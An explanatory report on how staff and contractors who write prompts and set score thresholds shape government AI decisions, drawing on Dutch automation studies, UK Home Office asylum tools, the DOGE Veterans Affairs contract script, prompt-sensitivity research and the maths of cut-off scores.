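# The technical staff and contractors who configure AI in government: their discretion, their accountability and the insider risk

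## Who configures a government AI system, and what they decide

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, score people for risk, summarise files and answer officials' questions. In many of these uses a person still makes the formal decision, and the software is an AI advisory system, which informs the decision by summarising, ranking, drafting or recommending. An engineer on the public payroll or a contractor may set up the system. A contractor is a private firm, or a person working for one, that builds, configures or runs a system for a public body. Whoever sets up the system chooses the model, writes its instructions, selects its data and decides when it should raise an alarm. Together, these settings are the system's configuration. Most look like routine technical choices, but some settle questions that a law has left open, or that voters assume a politician or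 a senior official has settled.

Some government AI systems give each case a risk score, a number that estimates from records of past cases how likely some outcome is, such as a benefit claim being fraudulent. The score has no effect until staff choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or takes an action. If a benefits office lowers its threshold from 70 to 60, every claimant who scored between the two now faces an inquiry, although neither the law nor their conduct has changed. Someone also has to decide what the score measures. Databases often don't record what a policy is meant to address, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place, such as health spending for health need.

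Systems that read and write text have other settings. They are built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model has general abilities, and the system prompt gives it a particular job. The system prompt is a set of standing written instructions that the model receives before any user's question and that users usually do not see. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has used a model working from written instructions to review contracts. Many systems add retrieval, a step in which the system picks documents from a collection and gives them to the model to answer from. Retrieval cannot supply a document that nobody put in the collection or that the search ranks too low.

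### From the counter to the code

Discretion is the freedom to choose among several lawful ways of carrying out a task or rule. For a long time, most citizens saw it only in the officials who dealt with them in person. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide latitude over what each person gets. They have too many cases, too few resources and clients who don't fit neatly into categories, so they cope by inventing routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy, and that much of public policy therefore comes from "crowded offices and daily encounters" rather than from legislatures. He considered automation as one answer to public discontent with such workers, but doubted that society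 was ready to leave decisions about people to machines.

Two decades later, parts of the Dutch state had gone a long way towards doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the office that gave grants to students. Its officials once knew many of their applicants and used their own judgement to assess each one's means. They gave girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a detailed law of 1986, clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who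 had allocated the grants. Then applicants began to enter their own data, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too.

Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a driver caught speeding might deal with a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, any of whom could take the circumstances into account. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine, with no human involvement unless the driver appealed. Prosecutors lost the power to reduce a fine for reasons such as a missing road sign.

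Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had become the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats, except that one of their choices governs every case. They have to make such choices because a statute never specifies everything software needs, such as which definition of income to use, what a vague term means or which databases to join. The paper's best evidence is the student-finance system, whose designers had written an interpretation of the travel-expense rules into the algorithm that an administrative court later rejected. Officials would once have made that interpretation case by case. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review such translations of law into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees online.

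They limited their claim to large "decision factories" that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

Bovens and Zouridis returned to the subject with van Eck, who had studied two more Dutch agencies. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that computers decided 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The systems were also linked by then. The tax office's decision fixes a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use to decide who qualifies for their own schemes. An early error or a debatable definition therefore affects decisions at other agencies, and some of the systems could not properly delete a wrong decision, only attach a note to it. The decision rules had grown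 over so many years that even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the software.

Zouridis and colleagues also found discretion in places the earlier article had not covered. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed improvements to management. Data analysts, a newer profession in these agencies, searched records for signs of fraud or for nudges that might change citizens' behaviour. Neither group had formal authority to decide anything, and ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application or link. The value of that approval depends on whether the person giving it understands what the developers have proposed, which the 2020 study did not measure.

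### One system, link by link

A system built on a language model usually has several organisations behind it, whereas the rule-based programs in the Dutch studies had more or less one. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two such tools in deciding asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in the applicant's country, and so relies on retrieval. The ministry piloted both in 2024. The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a co-author at SOAS University of London.

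The chain starts with OpenAI, the American company that developed GPT-4o, the model inside both tools. OpenAI determined what the model learned from and how it tends to behave, and customers cannot inspect most of that. The next company in the chain hosts the model. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes a summariser that runs on Microsoft's AI platform, with data in Amazon's cloud. When a host retires one version of a model, its customers have to move to another, which may summarise the same interview differently, and nobody further down the chain would know unless they ran the same transcripts through both versions.

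Someone then has to adapt the general model to the job, and public bodies often hire a contractor to do it. They write the system prompt, decide how the software splits long transcripts, choose which collections the search covers and set the output format. For example, the summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that the tool designers left these references out on purpose to keep the pilot technically simple. This is an ordinary way for a programmer to save work, but it removes the official's quickest means of checking a summary against a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. The ministry does not say whether the tool designers were contractors, its own staff or both.

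The public body's technical team can then accept, alter or refuse what a contractor delivers. During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it, and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This gave the specialists considerable power, because their idea of what a summary must contain determined what reached the official's desk. It was also a safeguard, though a laborious one to keep up at full scale. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the ministry made sure that faulty summaries did not reach caseworkers. The minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), begins with the principle of the "human in the loop", under which officials can use the tool to help them work on a claim but not to decide it.

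That human is the caseworker, who can change the fewest settings. A caseworker who distrusts a summary can go back to the transcript, but Alsherif and Deen report that nothing requires caseworkers to do so. In the Home Office's pilot, officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and the reviewers who sampled their decisions found no difference in quality. About six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. These are small numbers, and specialists had already removed the worst output, so they are weak evidence of what happens without that filter.

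Hardly anyone outside the chain can see the settings. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office refused to disclose the summariser's prompt, and that applicants do not learn that AI played a part in their case and cannot see or correct the summary of their own interview. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools, but it has not published them. As of June 2026, neither tool appeared in the government's public register of algorithmic tools, although an official blog post, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), had presented the register as compulsory.

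This kind of secrecy is a choice. The register entry for the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a writing tool for government communicators, names the team that owns it and its outside supplier, and mentions more than 50 ready-made prompts that staff can use. The entry for *Redbox*, a general assistant for civil servants that the British science and technology department (DSIT) built without an outside supplier, links to a public code repository. A ministry can more easily be open about an assistant for redrafting emails than about a tool for asylum cases, where it may worry that applicants will tailor their answers. But that worry hardly explains why the asylum tools have no entry at all.

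### The case for unelected designers

The usual checks on unelected officials cover the designers of government AI systems only in part. Legislatures have always left the details of applying their laws to inspectors, engineers, doctors and clerks. Bovens and Zouridis describe at length how, during the twentieth century, these people came to be kept in check by a superior's signature, a right to object and courts that review decisions. On one view, the designer is one more expert, and the old checks need some adjusting. The travel-expenses ruling supports this up to a point, because an ordinary court did examine the designers' choice. But most of the old checks start from a decision in somebody's case. A student could at least see that the grant was too small, while an asylum applicant who does not know that a summary exists cannot complain about what the prompt left out.

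Automation also has a real benefit when it takes decisions away from officials who would cut a girl's grant because she can sew. Bovens and Zouridis acknowledged this, citing research by Groothuis and Svensson in comparable agencies. It found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program of coded rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support, because officials then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis wondered whether the halfway arrangement, in which an official approves what a screen proposes, might be the worst of the three, and an AI advisory system is by definition a halfway arrangement.

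Other scholars doubt that discretion has moved that far. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite research on Dutch inspectors who worked around their new software, and Jorna and Wagenaar's finding that staff in heavily computerised agencies kept their room for interpretation, though less visibly. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treated the freedom to override an algorithm's recommendation as a budget that a caseworker spends over a fixed period. In records from a homelessness service, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, which suggests that frontline workers do more than press buttons. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that AI changes how discretion is organised more than whether it exists, and that human judgement returns when staff supervise the system or deal with exceptions,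 though it may also move to places where fewer people can see it.

These findings and the 2002 argument can both be true. A caseworker who overrides a recommendation changes one outcome, and only after noticing a problem with it. The person who sets the threshold or writes the prompt changes the starting point for every caseworker, including those who notice nothing wrong. Configuration can therefore still have a large effect on decisions, even though frontline discretion means it does not determine all of them.

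### Designers who do not think of themselves as designers

*Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, suggests that many of the people who choose the settings do not know they are making policy, and so cannot raise the matter with anyone. Nouws observed a consortium of 13 Dutch public bodies that were drafting rules for algorithms, and interviewed staff there and at four organisations. Interviewees described colleagues who saw an algorithm as plain automation that carries out a policy and adds nothing to it. One summed up the attitude as "just a system that does what it must do". The thesis's first proposition is that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems as long as they do not consider themselves designers.

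The way the work was organised helps to explain this. Officially the policy department was the client and the IT department its supplier. In practice the client often could not say precisely what it wanted, so the developers interviewed the client, reworded the question and ended up leading the project. Legal and privacy staff arrived late and had no control over the budget. One legal adviser, whose job included answering the ethical questions, told Nouws they were unable to do so. Politicians mostly took an interest after a scandal. Officials were even further removed from the design when an outside firm built the system. An interviewee in *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022), an earlier article from the same project, said that officials "fully trust the developer" to turn policy into an algorithm. Nouws connects this with what the American scholars Mulligan and Bamberger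 call a procurement mindset, the habit of treating a system that shapes policy as a product to buy.

The evidence comes from interviews in one country. From the way staff and their colleagues talked, Nouws inferred that staff underrate their influence, but nobody measured the influence itself. The sample probably understates the problem, though, because the consortium's members were already worried about algorithms. A small municipality that buys ready-made software has less reason to ask what it contains.

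How much it matters who configures a system depends first on how far the settings change its results. If rewording a prompt or shifting a threshold by a few points changed almost nothing, the choice of who does it would be a routine IT matter. If it changes who gets an inquiry, a benefit or a hearing, it also matters whether the officials who read the output would notice, and somebody should have to answer for the choice. Accountability, in the strict sense, is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is far from obvious which member of the chain behind an asylum summary owes that duty, or to whom. The problem also extends beyond honest engineers, because everyone in the chain with authorised access is an insider, a person who could harm the system by intent or by carelessness. Some insiders have privileged access, which lets them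 change the system's settings, data or logs as well as use it. An engineer needs this access to correct a bad prompt, but it also allows someone to write one.

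## How written instructions steer a language model

When an official types a question into a tool built on a language model, the tool's software gives the model a system prompt, then any documents that the official has uploaded or that retrieval has found, and puts the question near the end. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a technical guide from a company that hosts AI models, explains that the software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model works with. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and a last one marks the start of the reply. The model then continues the sequence, token by token. In the guide's example, the developer's system prompt asks for the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The reply uses pirate speech, which the user never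 requested, to explain that helicopters aren't food.

A language model receives instructions and documents as one text, so its makers train it to rank instructions that conflict. For OpenAI's models, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. In a government tool, whoever writes the system prompt holds the developer's place, so their instructions outrank those of the official who asks the question. If the system prompt limits every answer to two sentences, an official who asks for a full account may not get one.

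The company that makes the model, the firm that builds the tool and the agency that runs it can each add instructions, and each usually sees only its own, so often nobody has read the whole input. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested how an instruction's position affects six commercial models. The study gave the models information about the user, covering 50 demographic groups, in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six models described other groups with more bias, measured by the sentiment of the wording, when the information was in the system prompt. Placement could also change how the models ranked people for scarce resources. An official who tests a sentence in the chat window may therefore not see the effect it would have in the system prompt.

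Ranking the instructions doesn't help when two lines of the same prompt conflict or when a prompt uses an undefined term. OpenAI's models then fall back on defaults, which the company calls the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. A junior official given a vague instruction might go back and ask, but a script that feeds thousands of documents to a model usually leaves no opportunity for that. The model returns an answer for every document, filling in whatever the instruction left open.

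*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. It used 60 requirements that a developer might reasonably have for three tasks, such as that a travel adviser should warn about bad weather, and prompts that included some and left out others. Models met the missing requirement almost every time in 41.1% of cases. They did well on format, such as opening with a summary. The figure fell to 22.9% for rules that apply only in certain circumstances, which is a problem for government because many public rules are of this kind.

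A model's guesses about unstated requirements also changed between versions. After one update to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, its answers were 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement that text be easy to skim. Spelling out every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, wrote a script to sort them for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. He used the label "munchable" for contracts that the VA could cancel. He started on 17 March and finished a first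 version the next day, using AI to write part of the code. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and published its findings that June.

DOGE's script sent each Veterans Affairs contract to the model twice, first to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Each time, it combined the system prompt, instructions for that step and the first 10,000 characters of the contract, which covered only the opening pages. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the full wording of the prompts.

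The main test was whether a contract was "directly supporting patient care". The instructions put a bedside nurse at level 0, which was safe, as was a level 1 consultant whom the VA could not replace with its own staff. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" could be cut, as could any service that the VA's own employees could easily provide. Nobody had defined a layer. The model flagged internet connections for VA offices on the grounds that IT infrastructure is several layers away from clinical care. This was a fair application of the test as Lavingia had written it, but a hospital can't run without many things that are several layers away from a bedside.

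Other parts of the prompt conflicted. It told the model to spare the "maintenance of critical medical equipment", but also to flag "healthcare technology management", which is the term American hospitals use for looking after medical equipment. It listed audits and compliance reviews as exceptions, yet the model flagged many of them as "soft services", another category for cancellation. One flagged contract covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had found no details in the text it received, and it reasoned that a contract without evidence of essential care met the criteria for cancellation. The prompt had no rule for contracts whose opening pages contained too little information, and in this case the lack of information counted in favour of cancelling. An agency could defend that rule or its opposite, but it is a policy choice, and apparently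 nobody made it deliberately.

The best-known error came from the extraction step. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes used an outdated version of a contract or extracted an irrelevant number. Accurate values were available in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the errors, and that he had used an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. He said the older model was also the reason for the cut at 10,000 characters, though experts pointed out that other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much text.

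The prompt also contained "clarifications based on past analysis errors". According to ProPublica, all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought they probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the script was not aggressive enough. Anyone who adjusts a prompt after looking at its results is choosing which mistakes to look for.

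Lavingia says he never meant the list to decide anything. He put the munchable contracts at the top, handed the list to VA employees, and said no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. In his diary, which the blogger Werdmuller quoted with some scepticism, Lavingia wrote that the agency heads Trump had appointed made the real decisions and let DOGE take the blame.

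The figures partly support Lavingia's account. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica could identify at least two dozen of those as ones the script had flagged, though the VA released so little detail that the true overlap may be much larger. The quality of the review is harder to judge. VA staff told ProPublica that they often could not see who had made the final decision. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some of them had only a few hours and 255 characters to argue for keeping a contract. It is unknown whether the same conditions applied to his list.

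Lavingia was at least more open than most. He put a version of the script online with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him to find out why they had lost work. The Home Office, by contrast, has refused to release its asylum prompt. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that Lavingia lost his post after just over 50 days, having talked to the press about his work.

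DOGE used an even less detailed instruction to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Court papers published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the cuts, show that a DOGE employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could count. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the cancelled grants was worth $350,000 and paid for heating and air conditioning. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes the ruling, in which the court contrasted this yes-or-no question with the procedure Congress had set for ending a grant.

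### How much the wording and the model change

Neither case shows how many results a different prompt would have changed, because nobody published a comparison. Social scientists, who increasingly use language models to label texts, have run such comparisons on a large scale. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as marking sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They gave the tasks to 18 models, with at least five reasonable prompts for each task, and collected 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed. ("Hacking"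 has its statistical sense here, of reaching a false result through choices of method.)

GPT-4o performed best. When the human labels showed no difference between two groups, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaged across the two situations, its conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models and about 62% for conclusions picked at random.

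Those figures describe honest researchers who choose one sensible set-up. Someone who wants a particular answer can try several and keep the one that gives it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the study for public bodies, because a contractor who tries six drafts and delivers the one whose output the client likes leaves no trace in the finished system. By contrast, a log could record an unauthorised edit to a live prompt, like those to xAI's chatbot Grok.

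The 31% may not apply directly to government work. Statistical significance has a sharp cutoff, so a few changed labels can flip a borderline result, and error rates near the cutoff approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues also capped answers at 20 tokens, which left the models no room to reason, and all the models are now at least a year old. Adding examples or more detail to the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that the study's statistical model could account for. However, that figure is an average over many tasks, and a change of wording can raise the count in one task and lower it in another. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 paper on labelling texts for business research, looked at a single prompt and found much larger effects. Rearranging the prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared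 with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made almost no difference.

Newer models look better when their agreement with people is compared with how much people agree with each other. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, the latest of them GPT-5.5, label the same texts. All the labellers used the same codebook, the written rules for assigning labels. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, they scored 0.61 with each other, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, people scored 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44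 with them.

The disagreements clustered in the same texts. In the easier tasks, the models matched one human labeller about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66% when they disagreed. On texts where the labellers disagreed, the models also disagreed more with one another, and small changes to the prompt had more effect on most models. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one vague codebook, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. Two small older models did worse with the longer rules.

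The human benchmark is arguably weak. The three labellers were the study's own authors, working without training in each topic and from codebooks they had reconstructed from published articles. A trained team would probably have agreed more often. Still, the pattern fits the VA case. A change of wording matters most on contracts that careful people would also disagree about, and an official would once have used discretion on those.

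Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining labels as the truth, so a model that differed was counted as wrong. A government office often has no such truth to compare with. If two models sort the same borderline contracts differently, both results may fit a defensible reading of a bad instruction, and the agency will have adopted one of those readings without knowing it.

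Model choice matters for the same reason. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a comparison across 14 published studies in which different models agreed only moderately, with alphas between 0.16 and 0.69, and swapping the model sometimes reversed whether a finding was statistically significant. On political material, models can also lean left or right. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise, so an even-handed model would have scored about 0.33 for each leaning. Meta's Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right, with scores of about 0.50 to 0.56. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the small models leaned left and the largest leaned centre-right, so larger models were not reliably more neutral. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method, asking four models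 for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, and found that the better-written summaries were closer to left-leaning coverage of the same events.

A model's political leaning can change with the task, so a buyer cannot look it up as a fixed trait. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire to 66 models, and their answers agreed most with those of left-wing members of parliament. The leftward pattern did not carry over when nine leading models had to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A contractor who tests a model with abstract questions may therefore learn little about how it will treat actual bills.

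The text of a bill also rarely gives the reasons for it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and one fixed prompt, which asked for the most likely official justification. A separate model scored the results for closeness to the real explanatory memoranda. The three strongest models scored about 4.6 out of 5, and the three versions of Llama scored between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did well on standard legislation, such as bills that bring EU directives into national law. For politically unusual bills, they wrote plausible reasons that had no basis in the official ones. The sample is small, and the memoranda present the sponsors' own case for their bills, so a high score means that a model reproduced that case well, which is not what an adviser to the opposition would want.

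### Two summaries of one bill

The following example is invented. A bill requires landlords to insulate rented homes to a set standard by 2032. It exempts landlords with fewer than three rented homes, lets the others recover half their costs through higher rents, and lets the minister raise the standard later without a vote in parliament. Officials estimate in the notes to the bill that landlords will spend £4 billion and that the average tenant will save £200 a year on heating. A contractor setting up a summarising tool for legislators has drafted two prompts.

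| | Prompt A (invented) | Prompt B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Summarise this bill in about 40 words for a busy legislator. Say what problem it addresses, what it requires and who benefits. | Summarise this bill in about 40 words for a busy legislator. Say what it costs, who pays and what new powers it gives ministers. |
| Summary | The bill tackles cold, poorly insulated rented homes. Landlords must bring their properties up to a set insulation standard by 2032. Tenants would save an average of £200 a year on heating. Landlords who let fewer than three homes are exempt. | The bill would cost landlords about £4 billion by 2032. They could pass half of this on to tenants through higher rents. The minister could raise the insulation standard later without a vote in parliament. Landlords who let fewer than three homes would pay nothing. |
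| Leaves out | The cost, the rent increases and the minister's new power | The purpose of the bill and the savings for tenants |

Both prompts are reasonable, and a legislator might well have asked for either. Both summaries are accurate, so checking each sentence against the bill would reveal no errors. But a member who reads only the first might support the bill without knowing about the rent increases, and one who reads only the second might not learn that the bill is about cold homes. The contractor has decided which facts reach members first, though members may notice the gap, and it may not change their votes.

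An instruction to write a "balanced" summary leaves the model to choose which considerations to include, and 40 words can't hold them all. A longer summary would fit in more, but most bills are far longer than this one and would require the same choice even at 400 words. The tool could also offer both summaries, or use headings that members from several parties had agreed on. In each case somebody decides what a legislator most needs to know about a bill, and that decision depends little on the model's skill.

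### What a better model would fix

A current model would reduce or eliminate some of the VA script's failures. It could read a whole contract instead of the first few pages, and it would be much less likely to misread a value, although looking the figure up in the database would still be safer. It would probably also keep better track of a long list of exceptions. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook is encouraging here, because most of the recent models improved when the rules became longer and more precise, though the weakest got worse.

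Even a model that read contracts perfectly would have to be told whether a hospital's internet connection counts as patient care, and whether doubt should count for or against cancelling. Some of the missing knowledge is factual. For instance, the prompt told the model to flag work that VA staff could take over, while a hiring freeze stopped the VA from recruiting anyone to do it. A model with access to staffing records might have caught that. But it could not look up in any record how much risk to patients is acceptable for a given saving. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to praise its models' judgement, makes the same point about its own rules: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". A more capable model might even do more damage with a bad test, because it would apply the test more consistently and give more convincing reasons.

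Better models make it easier to find gaps in an instruction before anyone relies on it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models on the same texts, sending people the cases where the outputs differ, and rewriting the rules until clearer wording stops helping. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a related check, writing the same instruction in several equivalent ways and measuring how often the labels match. An agency could run both checks on a sample of contracts in a few days, and would probably have found that "multiple layers removed" means different things to different readers. Neither check would catch a term that every model applies the same way but a court would interpret differently.

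## How cut-off scores decide who is flagged

The wording of a prompt can change results in ways that are hard to predict. A threshold is easier to study because it is one number, and anyone with the records of past cases can work out what would have happened if it had been higher or lower. Whoever sets the threshold still has to decide which mistakes to tolerate.

A system that flags cases can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flag on a case with nothing wrong, such as an honest benefit claim, and a false negative is a case the system should have flagged but didn't. Raising the cut-off score produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. The result can be judged using the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the problem, and precision, which is the share of flagged cases that have it.

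Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims and 200 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 2%. The office is choosing between two cut-off scores.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 160 | 190 |
| Fraudulent claims missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 490 | 1,470 |
| All claims flagged | 650 | 1,660 |
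| Precision | about 25% | about 11% |

With the higher threshold, three out of four people the system flags are honest, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants. This is because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one. If 10% of claims were fraudulent and the system had the same error rates, it would catch 800 frauds, wrongly flag 450 people and have a precision of 64%. A supplier's precision figure from one agency may therefore be a poor guide to the system's precision at another.

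The lower threshold catches 30 more frauds and sends 980 more honest people through an inquiry, about 33 for each extra fraud. That might be acceptable if an inquiry means a clerk checks one document, but much less so if it stops someone's payments for two months.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

There is a formula for the best threshold, provided that the score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the problem occurs, so that of all the claims scored at 0.3, 30% turn out to be fraudulent. Call the score p, the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN. Flagging a claim does harm only if the claim is honest, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost of that is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

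(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful flag is relative to a missed case. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful flag, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of research on such scores, gives an example in which a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed case, which raises the threshold to 0.8. An office that flags everyone above 0.1 is therefore treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a wrongful flag, even if no one there has thought about it.

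In the invented office, 1,010 claims score between the two thresholds, and 30 of them, about 3%, are fraudulent. Flagging all 1,010 makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least 33 times as bad as opening an inquiry into an honest claimant. An office that considers it only nine times as bad should keep the higher threshold.

Part of the ratio depends on facts the office can find out, such as how much money an average fraud costs and how many hours an inquiry takes. But a wrongful flag mainly hurts the claimant, while taxpayers bear the cost of a missed fraud. How many honest families the state should put through an inquiry to catch one cheat is therefore a political judgement, and two parties could reasonably disagree about it. An office can avoid the argument by choosing a threshold that gives its staff a manageable number of cases. That is sensible management, but it still sets the ratio,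 and a cut in the staff budget would then change the ratio even if nobody had decided that fraud matters less.

Software can also choose the threshold. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a Google program for examining models, which searches for the best threshold once the user enters a cost ratio. If the user doesn't enter one, the program treats both mistakes as equally bad and looks for the threshold with the highest accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. In the invented office, the higher threshold gives the right result for about 94.7% of claims, while flagging nobody gives the right result for about 98%. An engineer who kept the default could therefore end up with a fraud detector that hardly ever flags anyone.

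The system can also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to an official. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) sets out the calculation. Suppose a missed case costs £900, a wrongful flag £100 and an official's review £45, and p is the probability that a claim should be flagged. Clearing a claim automatically is cheaper than reviewing it when p × 900 is less than 45, so when p is below 0.05. Flagging it automatically is cheaper than reviewing it when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 45, so when p is above 0.55. The official reviews everything in between. If a review cost more than £90, no claims would go to the official and the single threshold of 0.1 would apply again. The calculation assumes that the official is always right.

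All of this depends on how well the score is calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that developers can calibrate a score at the one threshold they expect to use, and that its values elsewhere may then be wildly unreliable. If a new minister asks for a lower threshold, staff should first check whether the scores around it are reliable.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

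Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used risk scores since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation whenever someone alleges abuse, so the Allegheny Family Screening Tool covers the other reports, such as those about neglect or truancy, which the county may investigate or close. The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, as a proxy for serious harm. A team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it under a county contract.

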